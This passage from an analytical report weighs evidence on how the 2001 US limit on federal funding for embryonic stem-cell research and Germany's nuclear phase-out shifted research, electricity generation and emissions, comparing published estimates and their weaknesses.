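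### A shortfall that mostly closed

Furman and colleagues tried to measure how far American research fell behind. For each year up to 2007, they counted the papers that cited any of 16 important early papers on human embryonic stem cells. They sorted the citing papers by the country of the corresponding author.

They then did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a method of silencing genes that American scientists had also pioneered in 1998 but that no government restricted. In this difference-in-differences comparison, if the number of American papers fell more relative to foreign ones in stem cells than in RNA interference, they attributed the extra fall to the policy.

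By this measure, American stem-cell output was 35 to 40% below the expected level after the policy. The shortfall was about 59% in 2002 and 2003 and 29% from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

The policy can't have caused all of this shortfall. The model also shows a drop of 51% in 2001, although Bush announced his decision in August of that year and Furman and colleagues estimate that a project takes six months to a year to reach print. They attribute the early drop to uncertainty after the November 2000 presidential election, but even that leaves little time for scientists to change their plans and for the change to appear in journals.

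The estimate also counts any papers the policy encouraged abroad as an American loss, so 35 to 40% is better read as an upper limit on the American decline.

### A count that found no loss

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They searched a large database of journals and found 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells published up to 2010. They compared each country's share of these papers with its share of papers in two unrestricted fields. They divided other countries into 34 with flexible rules on embryonic stem cells and 10 with tight ones.

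| Share of papers | Human embryonic stem cells, 1999–2010 | Other stem cells, 1999–2010 | RNA interference, 1998–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Countries with flexible rules | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Countries with tight rules | 11% | 28% | 25% |

Americans published as large a share of papers on embryonic stem cells as on RNA interference. This share was larger than in other stem-cell work, where Americans had published 31% of all papers since 1980. Vakili and colleagues concluded that the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American research.

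Most of the disagreement comes from the different periods the studies cover. Scientists published 42 of the 1,847 papers, or about 2%, in the first five years after Thomson's discovery. Even if Americans had published nothing in those years, their share over all twelve years would have changed little. Vakili and colleagues do mention an early American lag, which they say lasted until state money became available in 2005. Furman and colleagues' data end in 2007, so the slump weighs much more heavily in their average.

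Vakili and colleagues also looked for papers about the cells, while Furman and colleagues counted any paper that cited one of the 16 early papers. Counting citations tracks work that grew out of known discoveries, but it can miss research that didn't build on them.

The matching shares of 34% hide an American shortfall. Countries with tight rules published little on embryonic stem cells, so the American share should have risen as theirs fell. Comparing the United States with the flexible countries alone is more informative. For every 100 papers those countries published on each topic, Americans published about 63 on embryonic stem cells, 67 on other stem cells and 92 on RNA interference. The American shortfall is about 7% relative to other stem-cell work and about 30% relative to RNA interference.

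The choice of comparison field matters, and both fields have drawbacks. A comparison with adult or animal stem-cell research would be distorted because scientists who gave up on embryonic cells could easily switch to those fields. They could not easily switch to RNA interference, but it may have spread differently for technical reasons. Löser, Kobold and colleagues (2012) point out in *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* that RNA interference needs no rare material and only ordinary laboratory skills, whereas embryonic stem cells are hard to obtain and keep alive.

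### The earlier debate

Researchers had been debating the American position in the field since the middle of the decade. In 2006 Owen-Smith and McCormick reported that the United States had started to fall behind after 2001. Levine's *Trends in the geographic distribution of human embryonic stem-cell research*, which went online in 2016 but covers papers only up to 2004, found that the American share was significantly lower in embryonic stem cells than in five less controversial fields. The share fell sharply in 2003 and stayed near that level in 2004. Levine later suggested that some scientists had moved to companies, where they had less reason to publish.

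Löser, Schirm and colleagues disagreed in *Human Embryonic Stem Cell Lines and Their Use in International Research* (2010). They counted only papers whose authors had experimented with the cells, and found 989 published by the end of 2008. Americans published 41% of them, a share that hardly changed in six years. In their 2012 paper, Löser and colleagues found almost the same share for 2002–2006 and for 2007–2011.

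Löser's team found 31 experimental papers worldwide for 2003, the year in which Furman and colleagues put the low point of American research. Fourteen of them, or 45%, were American. Levine had counted every article that cited Thomson's 1998 paper, whether or not it reported work with the cells. Americans may therefore have kept up their experiments while writing fewer of the other papers that cited early work. But with only 31 papers, a few more or fewer would change this conclusion.

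The American share might have risen without the policy, so a steady share doesn't prove that the policy had no effect. The policy did not restrict research on reprogrammed adult cells, a closely related field in which Americans published 67% of the papers in 2008 and 49% in 2011. This could mean that the funding limit had held Americans back in embryonic-cell research, or that it had pushed them towards reprogrammed cells.

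On this evidence, American research probably lagged for about three years and then recovered. The field was still so small that the lag could have affected only a few papers.

### Making new cell lines

A total can hide a loss in one kind of research. Moon and Cho divided 993 papers into those on making new lines, those on turning the cells into specialised tissue and those on medical uses. The American share of work on specialised tissue rose after 2001, from 25% to 32% in 2002–2005. In the making of new lines it fell:

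| Papers on making new lines | 1998–2001 | 2002–2005 | 2006–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American share | 25% | 13.9% | 27.3% |
| American papers | 2 | 5 | 30 |

China and Britain each gained almost 17 percentage points between the first two periods, but the totals are so small that this amounts to about six papers each, which is weak evidence of displacement. Moon and Cho rely on a more convincing comparison. In 2002–2005, Americans contributed significantly less to making new stem-cell lines than to the field as a whole.

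It is also unclear how the 2001 policy caused the gap. The 1995 law already barred federal money from paying for the creation of new lines. Bush's policy gave scientists less reason to create them, because Americans with only federal money could not study them.

Scientists in Britain and Canada had a much wider choice of lines, but they mostly used the same ones as the Americans. Löser and colleagues found that 75% of American papers involved the Wisconsin lines or cells grown from them, compared with 74.5% in Britain and 90% in Canada. British and Canadian scientists probably preferred well-studied lines whose behaviour they could compare with published results. In Australia, South Korea and Sweden, fewer than 5% of papers involved the Wisconsin lines. Korean and Swedish scientists mostly used lines made in their own countries, and Australians used lines from a company in Singapore. The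 British and Canadian choices suggest that the limit on new lines did less damage to basic research than many feared, although scientists in the other three countries chose differently.

### Private and state money

Private donors were the first to replace the missing federal funds. Furman and colleagues think private spending on embryonic stem cells roughly equalled public spending in the years after the policy, though nobody has exact figures. Harvard University founded a stem-cell institute in 2004, and donors had given it about $50 million by 2006. Several of its scientists kept a separate laboratory for their embryonic work.

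Universities without rich donors had more trouble. By the same citation measure, American output fell by about 33% at the 25 leading research universities and 46% at other institutions. The leading universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while the others were still somewhat behind in 2007.

Several state governments began funding stem-cell research themselves. California had the largest programme, created in 2004 when voters approved Proposition 71, which allowed the state to borrow $3 billion for the research over about ten years. Connecticut, Illinois, Massachusetts and New Jersey began funding in 2005 or 2006, and Maryland and New York soon afterwards. Vakili and colleagues report that the states provided $250 million for human embryonic stem-cell research in 2007. NIH spent $88 million on it in the 2008 financial year.

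Laboratories had probably received less than the state figure by then. No state paid out research grants until New Jersey did in December 2005, and Furman and colleagues note that in 2007 states had still not awarded most of the approved money as grants. The recovery began in 2004, so state money can't have started it, but it could have sustained it.

The timing of publications within the United States fits that explanation. Until about 2007, the number of papers followed a similar trend in states with and without funding programmes. It then rose quickly in the states that had funded research early and fell in those that never did. California eventually produced 30% of American papers and Massachusetts 12%. The strong universities already in both states don't explain why the trends diverged around 2007, although they might have led to growth anyway.

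American scientists continued the same research with money from other domestic funders, and some of the work shifted between states. A few states, including Louisiana and South Dakota, passed restrictive laws, but little of this research was already taking place there. Scientists had to spend time on fundraising and duplicate equipment, and some of the replacement money might otherwise have gone to other medical research.

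### Partners and moves abroad

Working with a foreign laboratory was another way around the limit. Furman and colleagues found that papers written only by Americans fell well below the expected level, while papers with both American and foreign authors fell behind in 2001 but not afterwards. Moon and Cho found foreign co-authors on 26 of 37 American papers (70%) about making new stem-cell lines, compared with 23% of American papers about RNA interference.

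But collaboration was already common before the policy. Moon and Cho's own figures show foreign co-authors on 10 of 14 American embryonic stem-cell papers from 1998 to 2001, and on about 40% of later papers. Only a few laboratories in the world could grow these cells in the 1990s, and Thomson had worked with a group in Israel.

Vakili and colleagues found that from 2002 to 2010, American embryonic stem-cell researchers worked with partners in countries with flexible rules 3.9 times as often as with partners in countries with tight rules, compared with 1.5 times in the comparison fields. They interpret this as a hedge against restrictions at home. But the flexible countries also published about five times as many embryonic stem-cell papers as the others, so the Americans may have worked with them more often because more potential partners were there.

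Few scientists are known to have emigrated because of the limit. The most prominent to leave was Roger Pedersen of the University of California, San Francisco, who announced in July 2001 that he was moving to Cambridge in England, where he could expect public support. He decided to move before Bush announced the policy, so uncertainty about American funding explains his move better than the limit itself.

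Foreign governments and scientists also saw an opportunity. Several people whom Dominique McMahon interviewed in China, India and Brazil, in work cited by Vakili and colleagues, said that American reluctance made stem-cell medicine a good field to enter. Research could plausibly have shifted abroad this way without anyone leaving the United States. It is hard to know how much of the growth abroad would have happened anyway, particularly in China, where science of every kind was expanding. China in fact published a smaller share of the world's papers on human embryonic stem cells (6%) than on other stem cells (11%).

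### Countries with tighter rules

The outcome was very different in countries that prohibited or tightly controlled the research itself. The ten countries that Vakili and colleagues classed as constrained, including Germany, France, Italy and Japan, published 28% of papers on other stem cells but only 11% of those on human embryonic stem cells. Germany's share was 8% for other stem cells and 4% for human embryonic ones, and Italy's was 4% and 1%.

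Japan's classification is open to dispute. Furman and colleagues describe the country as permissive, as do Moon and Cho, and most Japanese papers used lines that Kyoto University had made. The contrast is much the same without Japan, as the remaining nine countries account for about 7% of embryonic stem-cell papers and 19% of the other papers.

The funding limit did much less harm than a ban, most likely because American scientists who lost federal support could look for private donors, while a ban made the research illegal however it was funded. Public attitudes may also have contributed to the difference, because countries that restrict embryo research tend to have more people who object to it, including some scientists and private funders.

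Research continued even in Germany, where, *Globalization of Stem Cell Science* explains, the law banned scientists from making stem-cell lines but let them import older ones. The cut-off date was January 2002 until parliament moved it to May 2007. All the German papers that Löser and colleagues found up to 2008 used lines imported from Wisconsin, and German output grew over the following three years.

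The figures don't show whether the missing research moved to other countries or never took place. Shares must add up to 100%, so when ten countries publish less, the other countries' shares rise even if their output doesn't. If the flexible countries and the United States had divided the rest of the field in the same proportion as other stem-cell work, their shares would have been about 53% and 35%. The actual shares were 54% and 34%. A loss of research in the constrained countries would therefore produce almost the same shares as a move abroad.

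### Reprogrammed adult cells

In 2007 teams in Japan and the United States, one of them Thomson's, inserted a few genes into human skin cells and turned them into cells very similar to embryonic stem cells. These induced pluripotent stem cells can become almost any type of cell. Making them does not destroy an embryo, and because they can be made from the patient's own cells, the immune system may be less likely to reject tissue grown from them.

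Reprogrammed cells arrived too late to explain the American recovery, most of which had already happened. At first they also increased demand for embryonic cells, which scientists needed as a standard for checking the reprogrammed ones. Löser and colleagues counted 512 papers on reprogrammed human cells up to 2011, and 392 of them also used embryonic cells. The number of embryonic stem-cell papers kept rising, though more slowly after 2009.

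*Freeze! You Are Under a Ban* (FatStarfish 2023), a student thesis written under a pen name, tried to measure the substitution using patents. It found that American patents on embryonic stem cells fell well behind those on RNA interference after 2001. Including patents on reprogrammed cells shrank the gap by more than half. But the worldwide gap was almost twice the American one, so inventors outside the United States fell behind by nearly as much. Since Bush's policy did not apply to them, the comparison probably reflects rapid growth in RNA interference more than any effect of the policy.

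Reprogrammed cells eventually replaced embryonic ones in some research. NIH spending on embryonic cells has been roughly flat since 2019, while its spending on reprogrammed cells has kept rising. By then federal policy no longer favoured the older lines, so scientists presumably chose reprogrammed cells because they were easier to obtain and use.

### Federal policy in 2026

President Barack Obama lifted Bush's limit in March 2009. NIH then set up a register of lines that met its ethical rules, and federally funded scientists could use any line on it, regardless of when the line was made. The 1995 prohibition remained, so scientists still could not use federal money to make new lines.

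On 23 January 2026 NIH stopped reviewing new lines for the register while it considers whether research still needs embryonic cells. It cited advances in reprogrammed cells and a decline in applications, and noted that it had last approved a line in December 2023 (NIH, 2026). The 503 lines already on the register remain eligible for federal funding, and more than 200 of them carry mutations linked to disease. The pause is therefore much milder in practice than the 2001 policy, which left scientists with 21 usable lines.

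NIH accepted public comments until 24 April. That day, 23 members of Congress asked the agency to end its support for embryonic stem-cell research, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anti-abortion Republicans call on NIH to stop human embryonic stem cell research* (2026). One of them was Senator Roger Wicker, a sponsor of the 1995 prohibition. The International Society for Stem Cell Research argued that nothing can yet fully replace embryonic cells and asked NIH to resume its reviews. FASEB, a federation of American biology societies, made the same request, as Randolph (2026) reported in *FASEB Comments on NIH RFI on hESC Utility*.

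## Germany's exit from nuclear power

Germany closed all 17 of its nuclear reactors between 2011 and 2023, and their owners could not move them abroad. In the early years, German coal plants generated most of the replacement electricity, and higher net imports from neighbouring countries covered about a fifth. Foreign reactors probably generated hardly any more than they would have without the closures.

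### The decisions of 2000, 2010 and 2011

Germany's first nuclear power stations date from the 1960s and its last new reactor from 1989. Opposition grew after 1986, when fallout from the Chernobyl accident in the Soviet Union reached the country. In 1998 the Greens entered the federal government as partners of the Social Democrats, and in 2000 the government and the power companies agreed to end nuclear power. *Understanding the German Nuclear Exit*, published by the Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to the Greens, gives 2022 as the deadline for the last closures. Each reactor had a quota of electricity it could still generate, so its exact closing date depended on how quickly the companies used the quota. Only two old reactors had closed by 2010.

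In late 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's centre-right government extended the reactors' lifetimes, which would have kept the newest ones running into the 2030s. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. Within days Merkel's government suspended the extension and took the oldest reactors off the grid. By the end of May it had decided to keep those reactors closed and to shut the rest by 2022.

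| Date of closure | Reactors | Capacity (gigawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 8 | 8.4 |
| June 2015 | 1 | 1.3 |
| December 2017 | 1 | 1.3 |
| December 2019 | 1 | 1.4 |
| December 2021 | 3 | 4.1 |
| 15 April 2023 | 3 | 4.1 |

The last three reactors were due to close at the end of 2022, but the government kept them running through the winter because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

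The 2011 decision largely restored the timetable of 2000. Its effect therefore looks modest when measured against the 2000 agreement, under which some of the oldest reactors would probably have used up their quotas within a few years anyway. The effect looks much larger against the 2010 extension, which had been in place for only a few months. Most published estimates use neither baseline and assume instead that the closed reactors would have kept running.

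### What replaced the first reactors

Germany's nuclear output fell from 135 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2010 to 71 in 2017, while wind, solar and hydroelectric output rose from 61 to 157. Coal output hardly changed, and net exports of electricity grew from 3.5 to 33.5 TWh. On these figures, renewables replaced the reactors and no production moved abroad. But if the reactors had kept running, coal output might have fallen and exports might have grown even more.

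Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, tried to estimate what would have happened without the closures. The German case suits this kind of study because the government shut eight reactors suddenly and for reasons unrelated to the electricity market. In the twelve months after March 2011, coal and gas plants ran more than they had at the same level of demand in the year before. That comparison is less reliable over longer periods because coal grew cheaper relative to gas after 2011, old plants closed and new ones opened, and companies knew about the later reactor closures years in advance.

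Hourly data for individual plants exist only from 2015, so to cover 2010 to 2017 the researchers trained a machine-learning model on about 4.5 million hourly records of power plants and cross-border flows. The model, a random forest, combines the predictions of many decision trees. Its most important inputs included each plant's type and running costs, the amount of cheaper capacity available, and the demand left after wind and solar generation. The model treated each border connection as a power plant, with imports as its output and exports as negative output.

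They then ran the model twice for every hour. The first run used actual conditions. For the second, they assumed that the closed reactors had kept operating at about 80% of capacity, and they subtracted that electricity from the demand left for other plants. The difference between the two runs is the estimated effect of the closures:

| Source | Change caused by the closures (TWh a year) | Share of lost nuclear output |
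|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | −53.2 | |
| Hard coal | +28.5 | 54% |
| Net imports | +10.2 | 19% |
| Gas | +8.3 | 16% |
| Lignite (brown coal) | +6.1 | 11% |
| Oil | +0.4 | 1% |

The import replacement share was therefore about 19%. Germany remained a net exporter of electricity in these years, but its net exports were about 17 TWh a year, when they would have been about 27 TWh without the closures. Its neighbours had to generate more of their own electricity as a result.

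Very little of that extra foreign generation can have been nuclear. Reactors cost only about $10 per megawatt-hour to run, so their owners normally run them whenever they are available. The plants that increase output during a shortage are more expensive to run and mostly burn coal or gas. The displacement ratio for nuclear power was therefore probably close to zero, at least in the short run.

The estimate of 53.2 TWh in lost output is somewhat high. Measured against actual output in 2010, the loss averaged about 45 TWh a year. Two of the eight reactors closed in 2011 had already been idle, one since 2007 and the other since 2009, and the model may include output they would not have produced.

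The division between coal and gas is also uncertain. When Jarvis and colleagues tested the model on data they had held back, it explained 93% of the variation in how much each plant ran over a year. But its average for hard coal with the closures in place, 118 TWh, is well above the recorded output in both 2010 (94 TWh) and 2017 (84 TWh), and its average for gas, 40 TWh, is below the recorded output in both years (54 and 72 TWh). Output in the years between could have been different, but the model may assign too much output to coal and too little to gas, in which case its estimate of the extra pollution is too high.

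The four companies that owned Germany's reactors also owned many of its coal plants, so some of the domestic shift from nuclear to coal took place within the same companies. Nuclear operating profits fell by an estimated $1.6 billion a year, while profits from coal and lignite rose by about $0.7 billion.

### From $12 billion to €3–8 billion

Jarvis and colleagues put the cost of the closures at $12.2 billion a year. Most of that is the $8.7 billion value they place on about 1,100 deaths a year, which they estimate were caused by air pollution from burning more fossil fuels. Additional carbon dioxide costs $1.8 billion and more expensive generation costs $1.6 billion. They estimate that lower accident risk and less nuclear waste save $0.2 billion a year.

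When Jarvis and colleagues published the study as a journal article in 2022, they gave a range of €3 billion to €8 billion, down from $12.2 billion in the working paper. Currency explains little of the change, since $12.2 billion was worth about €11 billion in 2017. According to Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, the newer analysis differs in using data up to 2019 and allowing for faster investment in renewables. Faster investment doesn't seem to be enough to explain the change either, since the working paper's estimate fell only to $10.4 billion when it allowed for an additional 30 TWh of renewable power by the end of the period.

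The treatment of deaths has a much larger effect on the total. The working paper values a life at $7.9 million. Using the OECD's estimate of $3 million for Germany lowers the total to $6.4 billion. A different method, based on readings from pollution monitors near the plants instead of reported emissions, found fewer than half as many deaths, which would bring the total to about $8 billion. The article's lower range is therefore probably due more to how deaths were measured and valued than to any new finding about electricity. The article still concludes that coal and net imports replaced most of the lost output.

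The closures could have been worthwhile if they prevented a catastrophe. In the working paper, the chance of a Fukushima-sized accident in Germany over 21 years would have had to be about one in three for the benefits to equal the costs. If the closures cost €3–8 billion a year, the same calculation gives a chance between one in ten and one in four. Research that the paper cites implies a risk of 1% or less if German reactors were as dangerous as the world average. At that risk, Germans would have to be extraordinarily averse to such an accident for the closures to be worthwhile, though many may reasonably want to pay more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster that could make part of a crowded country uninhabitable.

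### The European emissions cap

The working paper estimates that the closures raised German carbon dioxide emissions by 36.3 million tonnes a year, or 13% of what the country's fossil-fuel power plants would otherwise have emitted. This figure excludes emissions in other countries. If coal or gas plants abroad generated all of the missing 10.2 TWh, they would have added very roughly 5 to 9 million tonnes.

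The European Union's emissions trading system complicates this total. Power stations and large factories must hand over a permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and the EU limits the number of permits. When German coal plants run more, they need more permits, which pushes up the price. A Polish power company or a Spanish cement maker then has more reason to cut its emissions and sell or save the permits. If the number of permits is fixed and companies eventually use them all, extra emissions in Germany lead to equal cuts elsewhere, now or later, so the emissions leakage is negative and cancels the whole increase. Economists call this the waterbed effect, because pressing down on one part of a waterbed makes another part rise.

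On that reasoning, the exit had no lasting effect on Europe's carbon dioxide emissions, and the $1.8 billion climate cost should be subtracted from the total. But in the years after 2011 companies held a large surplus of permits, so nobody had to cut emissions immediately when German coal plants used more of them. In 2018 the EU changed the rules to deal with the surplus. Since 2019 a reserve has withdrawn permits from sale when too many are in circulation, and since 2023 the EU has permanently cancelled those in the reserve above a certain limit.

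The cancellations weaken the waterbed effect. Suppose a German coal plant used a permit in 2015 because a reactor had closed. Had the reactor stayed open, the permit might have remained in the surplus, entered the reserve and been cancelled. In that case, no other company cut its emissions to offset the plant's, and the exit added carbon dioxide to the atmosphere. The amount added depends on how many of the permits would have been cancelled, so it lies between zero and the full increase in German emissions caused by the exit.

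The EU emissions cap doesn't offset the harm to people living near coal plants. It covers carbon dioxide and a few other greenhouse gases, but not the soot, sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides that cause most of the estimated cost. Emission cuts elsewhere, such as at a cement works in Spain, don't reduce this pollution in the Ruhr.

### The last three reactors

The final closures on 15 April 2023 removed much less electricity than those of 2011. *One Year Since Germany's Nuclear Exit* (2024), by the German solar research institute Fraunhofer ISE, compares the twelve months before and after the 2023 closures and puts net imports in the later period at 23 TWh. The *Q&A* by Clean Energy Wire, a Berlin news service, gives similar figures, with net imports of 22 TWh.

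| TWh | Last year with reactors | First year without |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 29.5 | 0 |
| Renewables | 237 | 270 |
| Fossil fuels and waste | about 209 | 154 |
| Net imports | −21 | +22 |

The reactor closures can't account for the whole 43 TWh swing in Germany's electricity trade, which critics saw as proof that the country had replaced its own nuclear power with foreign electricity. Dividing the swing by the lost nuclear output gives an import replacement share of about 146%, meaning that imports rose by more than the reactors had been producing. Fossil-fuel output fell at the same time.

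The year before the closures was a poor baseline because many French reactors were out of service in 2022 and Germany exported electricity to cover the shortage. German exports would have fallen when those reactors returned, even if Germany had not closed three of its own. German suppliers also bought electricity abroad in the summer of 2023 because hydroelectric, wind and solar plants in the Alps and Scandinavia produced it more cheaply than German coal plants, whose fuel and emission permits were expensive.

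Germany had enough power stations to meet its own demand. According to Fraunhofer ISE, it had about 90 gigawatts of plants that could run regardless of the weather, compared with a load of around 75 gigawatts. Even so, coal use in power stations fell to its lowest level in more than half a century. Demand also fell by about 2%, partly because industry was producing less.

The closures must have caused some of the increase in imports, since keeping the three reactors open would have reduced demand for foreign electricity, but nobody has produced a good estimate of how much. Jarvis and colleagues' 19% comes from years when Germany had plenty of coal plants that could compete with foreign suppliers, so the share was probably higher in 2023. About a quarter of the imports came from France, according to Robert Habeck, then the economy minister. French reactors had come back into service because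 repairs were finished, not in response to German demand, so these imports don't show that nuclear generation moved from Germany to France. Italy and Austria, which gave up nuclear power long before Germany, have depended on imports for much longer.

### Whether renewables filled the gap

Bruno Burger, who runs Fraunhofer ISE's electricity database, concluded from the 2023–24 figures that renewable power had replaced nuclear power. Renewable output grew by 33 TWh in the first year without reactors, slightly more than the reactors had been generating. Between 2010 and 2017, renewable output also grew by more than nuclear output fell.

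Opponents of the exit reply that those wind turbines and solar panels could have replaced coal instead. Núñez-Mujica, Pineda and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *The German Nuclear Phase-Out*, written for WePlanet, a network of campaign groups, and the Anthropocene Institute, which promotes new energy technology. They accept that renewables made up for the lost volume of electricity but argue that coal plants ran for longer than they otherwise would have.

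The reply is largely right. Wind and solar plants cost almost nothing to run, so they generate power whenever the weather allows, with or without reactors on the grid. If the reactors had stayed open, operators would have cut back plants with higher running costs, mainly those burning coal and gas, and some of the extra electricity would have gone abroad. Burger correctly describes how the mix changed from one year to the next, but that change is not the same as the effect of closing the reactors.

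The reply assumes that Germany would have built the same wind and solar plants without the exit, which is less certain. The government that agreed the exit in 2000 also introduced guaranteed prices for renewable power that year, and its supporters saw the two as one policy. After Fukushima, Germany raised its target for renewable electricity in 2020 from 30% to 35%. Jarvis and colleagues estimated that the higher target added about 30 TWh of renewable output by 2017, and they tested what would follow if the exit had caused all of it. Their main result still held, because the additional output built up gradually and fossil-fuel plants generated only about 5 TWh a year less than in the main estimate.

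The closures probably did not encourage renewables through the market, because they raised wholesale prices only a little and owners of wind and solar plants received guaranteed prices anyway. A political effect is harder to rule out. If Germany had kept its reactors, it might have had a weaker Green Party and less urgency about wind power, or it might have kept the same subsidies and closed its coal plants earlier.

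In 2014 Sigmar Gabriel, the Social Democrat in charge of energy policy and a prominent supporter of the exit, wrote to the Swedish prime minister that Germany could not give up nuclear power and coal at the same time. Kharecha and Sato estimate in State of the Planet, a Columbia University site, that Germany and Japan together could have prevented about 28,000 early deaths and 2.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions between 2011 and 2017 by cutting coal instead of nuclear power. Most of the lost reactors were Japanese, so the figure is a poor guide to the effect in Germany alone.

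### The estimate of 950 million tonnes

Núñez-Mujica and colleagues calculate that the exit had caused 950 million tonnes of additional carbon dioxide emissions by March 2026, about one and a half times Germany's emissions in 2025. They also attribute more than 24,000 deaths to the exit. These estimates come from WePlanet, which advocates keeping and expanding nuclear power, but the method is simple enough to check.

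One estimate of the emissions from replacing Germany's lost nuclear power starts with nuclear output in 2010, 133 TWh, and subtracts the actual output in each later year. The losses add up to 1,086 TWh. The estimate assumes that coal replaced 98% of the missing electricity until 2023 and gas the other 2%, with a growing share for gas since then. Multiplying the replacement coal and gas power by standard emission rates gives the total emissions.

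For the early years, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues reach a result not far from that of Jarvis and colleagues. They find 285 million tonnes for 2011 to 2017, while the working paper by Jarvis and colleagues gives 36.3 million tonnes a year, or about 247 million over nearly the same period. Núñez-Mujica and colleagues assume too much coal but start from a smaller loss of nuclear output, and the two differences partly cancel out.

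About 70% of the 950 million tonnes comes from later years, for which the assumptions are much harder to defend. Under this method, coal replaced about 124 TWh of lost nuclear output in 2023. All of Germany's fossil-fuel and waste plants generated only 154 TWh in the year after the last closures, so the calculation implies that Germany would have burned practically no coal for electricity if it had kept its old reactors. Some of the nuclear power would surely have replaced imports or been exported instead, as in Jarvis and colleagues' model. Applying their ratio of extra German emissions to lost nuclear output to the same 1,086 TWh gives about 740 million tonnes. Even that estimate applies a ratio from the coal-heavy 2010s to years when Germany had much less coal power to replace.

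Keeping output at its 2010 level until 2026 is also a generous assumption, because the oldest reactors had started in the 1970s and a study that Jarvis and colleagues cite estimated that longer lifetimes would have required investment of about €500 million per reactor. A little over a third of the total, 335 million tonnes, falls after 2022, by which time the 2000 agreement would also have closed the last reactor. These tonnes can reasonably be attributed to the overall policy of giving up nuclear power, but not to Merkel's 2011 decision.

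WePlanet's *Graveyard silence or calm before the storm?* put avoidable emissions up to 2023 at 730 million tonnes. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* (Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues, 2025), by a team that included two of the same researchers, used hourly data and found 230 million tonnes of avoidable emissions and 5,800 deaths. The hourly data begin in 2015, which probably explains part of the gap. But the WePlanet report attributes almost 600 million tonnes to 2015–2023 alone, so the shorter period can't explain all of it.

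The report also treats the emissions cap inconsistently. It counts €74 billion for power companies' permits as a cost of the exit, using the 2025 price for every year, although permits cost far less in the 2010s. Governments also received most of that money when they sold the permits. And if German plants bought permits that other companies then had to do without, some of the 950 million tonnes did not add to European emissions. A fair conclusion is that the exit raised German emissions by several hundred million tonnes, but by less than 950 million, and that it raised global emissions by less than German emissions.

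### Reactor builders, fuel and skills

Siemens, the engineering company that had built Germany's reactors, announced in September 2011 that it would leave the nuclear business. Its chief executive, Peter Löscher, said the company was responding to the position of German society and politicians on nuclear power. Siemens dropped a planned partnership with the Russian state company Rosatom but continued to sell parts, such as steam turbines, that conventional power stations also use.

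The restriction caused the last step of this withdrawal, but Siemens had already given up control of much of the business. In 2001 it merged its reactor division into a joint company with the French manufacturer Framatome, keeping only 34%, and in 2009 it decided to give up that share too. German reactor engineers at the former Siemens offices in Erlangen continued working under French ownership, so, as with Hoechst's insulin plant, control moved abroad but much of the work stayed in Germany.

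Germany no longer generates nuclear power but still makes nuclear fuel for export. The exit law did not close the uranium enrichment plant at Gronau or the factory at Lingen that assembles fuel for foreign reactors. Clean Energy Wire reported in 2024 that France and Russia had agreed to produce fuel rods in Germany, which would require changes to the Lingen factory. Anti-nuclear groups objected that this would undermine the exit and help finance Russia's war.

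Germany has lost nuclear skills, but the loss is hard to measure. Núñez-Mujica and colleagues write of decades of lost expertise but do not count how many engineers retired, changed industry or moved abroad. Dismantling keeps some nuclear specialists employed, since 29 German reactors were in the last stage of decommissioning by early 2024. But taking a reactor apart requires different skills from running one, and the people who ran the plants are getting older.

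There is no good evidence that other countries built more reactors because Germany closed its own. World nuclear capacity fell by 1 gigawatt in 2023, as closures removed more capacity than five newly connected reactors added. France plans at least six new reactors, but its ageing fleet and climate targets are reason enough to build them. Reactors are also so slow and expensive to build that a modest shortfall in Germany would be a weak reason to order one. Companies could expand coal, gas, wind and solar output much faster.

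Germany's exit did not start a lasting series of similar exits. Belgium, Switzerland, Spain and South Korea all planned to give up nuclear power, but public alarm about Fukushima is a more obvious cause than Germany's example. South Korea had put its plans on hold by 2022. In 2024 more than two dozen governments, including those of France, Japan and the United States, called for a nuclear revival.

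Factories that use a lot of electricity could have moved abroad even though reactors did not. Núñez-Mujica and colleagues argue that high power prices drove some production out of Germany. The exit can account for only a small part of those prices. Jarvis and colleagues estimate that the early closures raised wholesale prices by about 4%, and the consultancy Prognos thought that keeping the last reactors would have saved 0.3 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024, about 1% of a household's bill. The difference would be a larger share of energy-intensive firms' bills, because they pay lower taxes and network charges. But the jump in gas prices after Russia's invasion of Ukraine was many times larger.

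### The debate in 2026

Brussels Signal's *Germany's shut down of nuclear plants a 'huge mistake', says Merz* reported that in January 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz called the exit a "huge mistake" and complained that Germany lacked generating capacity. His Christian Democrats, who ordered the 2011 closures under Merkel, have proposed examining whether the newest reactors could restart, but have no concrete plan. The Greens consider the exit final. The far-right Alternative for Germany proposed a restart in March, according to the Taiwanese news agency CNA (2026).

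Public support for the exit has weakened. In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans favoured it. In a 2024 poll for the price-comparison company Verivox, 51% called it a mistake and 28% fully backed it. The questions differed, so the size of the change is uncertain, but the energy crisis occurred between the two polls and very likely changed some minds.

World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026) reported that a group of former plant managers and nuclear engineers wrote to the government in June that restarting Germany's nuclear plants was technically feasible and sensible. In late November, the expert council of R21, a German think tank, made a similar appeal for nuclear power to play a larger role, as described in Euronews' *Kernenergie als Lösung* (2026). Other European governments have been moving toward nuclear power. On 4 December, Heatmap News'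 *Europe's Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) noted that pro-nuclear parties were set to lead in Spain and treated Germany as the big remaining question.

Restarting the reactors would be much harder than cancelling their closure would have been in 2022. Operators have removed the fuel from the last reactors and partly dismantled them, and the plants would need new licences, safety reviews and staff. Brussels Signal cites estimates that bringing back closed reactors would cost from hundreds of millions to billions of euros. Even Núñez-Mujica and colleagues, who regard the exit as a disaster, expect a restart to become less likely as the dismantling continues.

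## Italy and Austria without nuclear power

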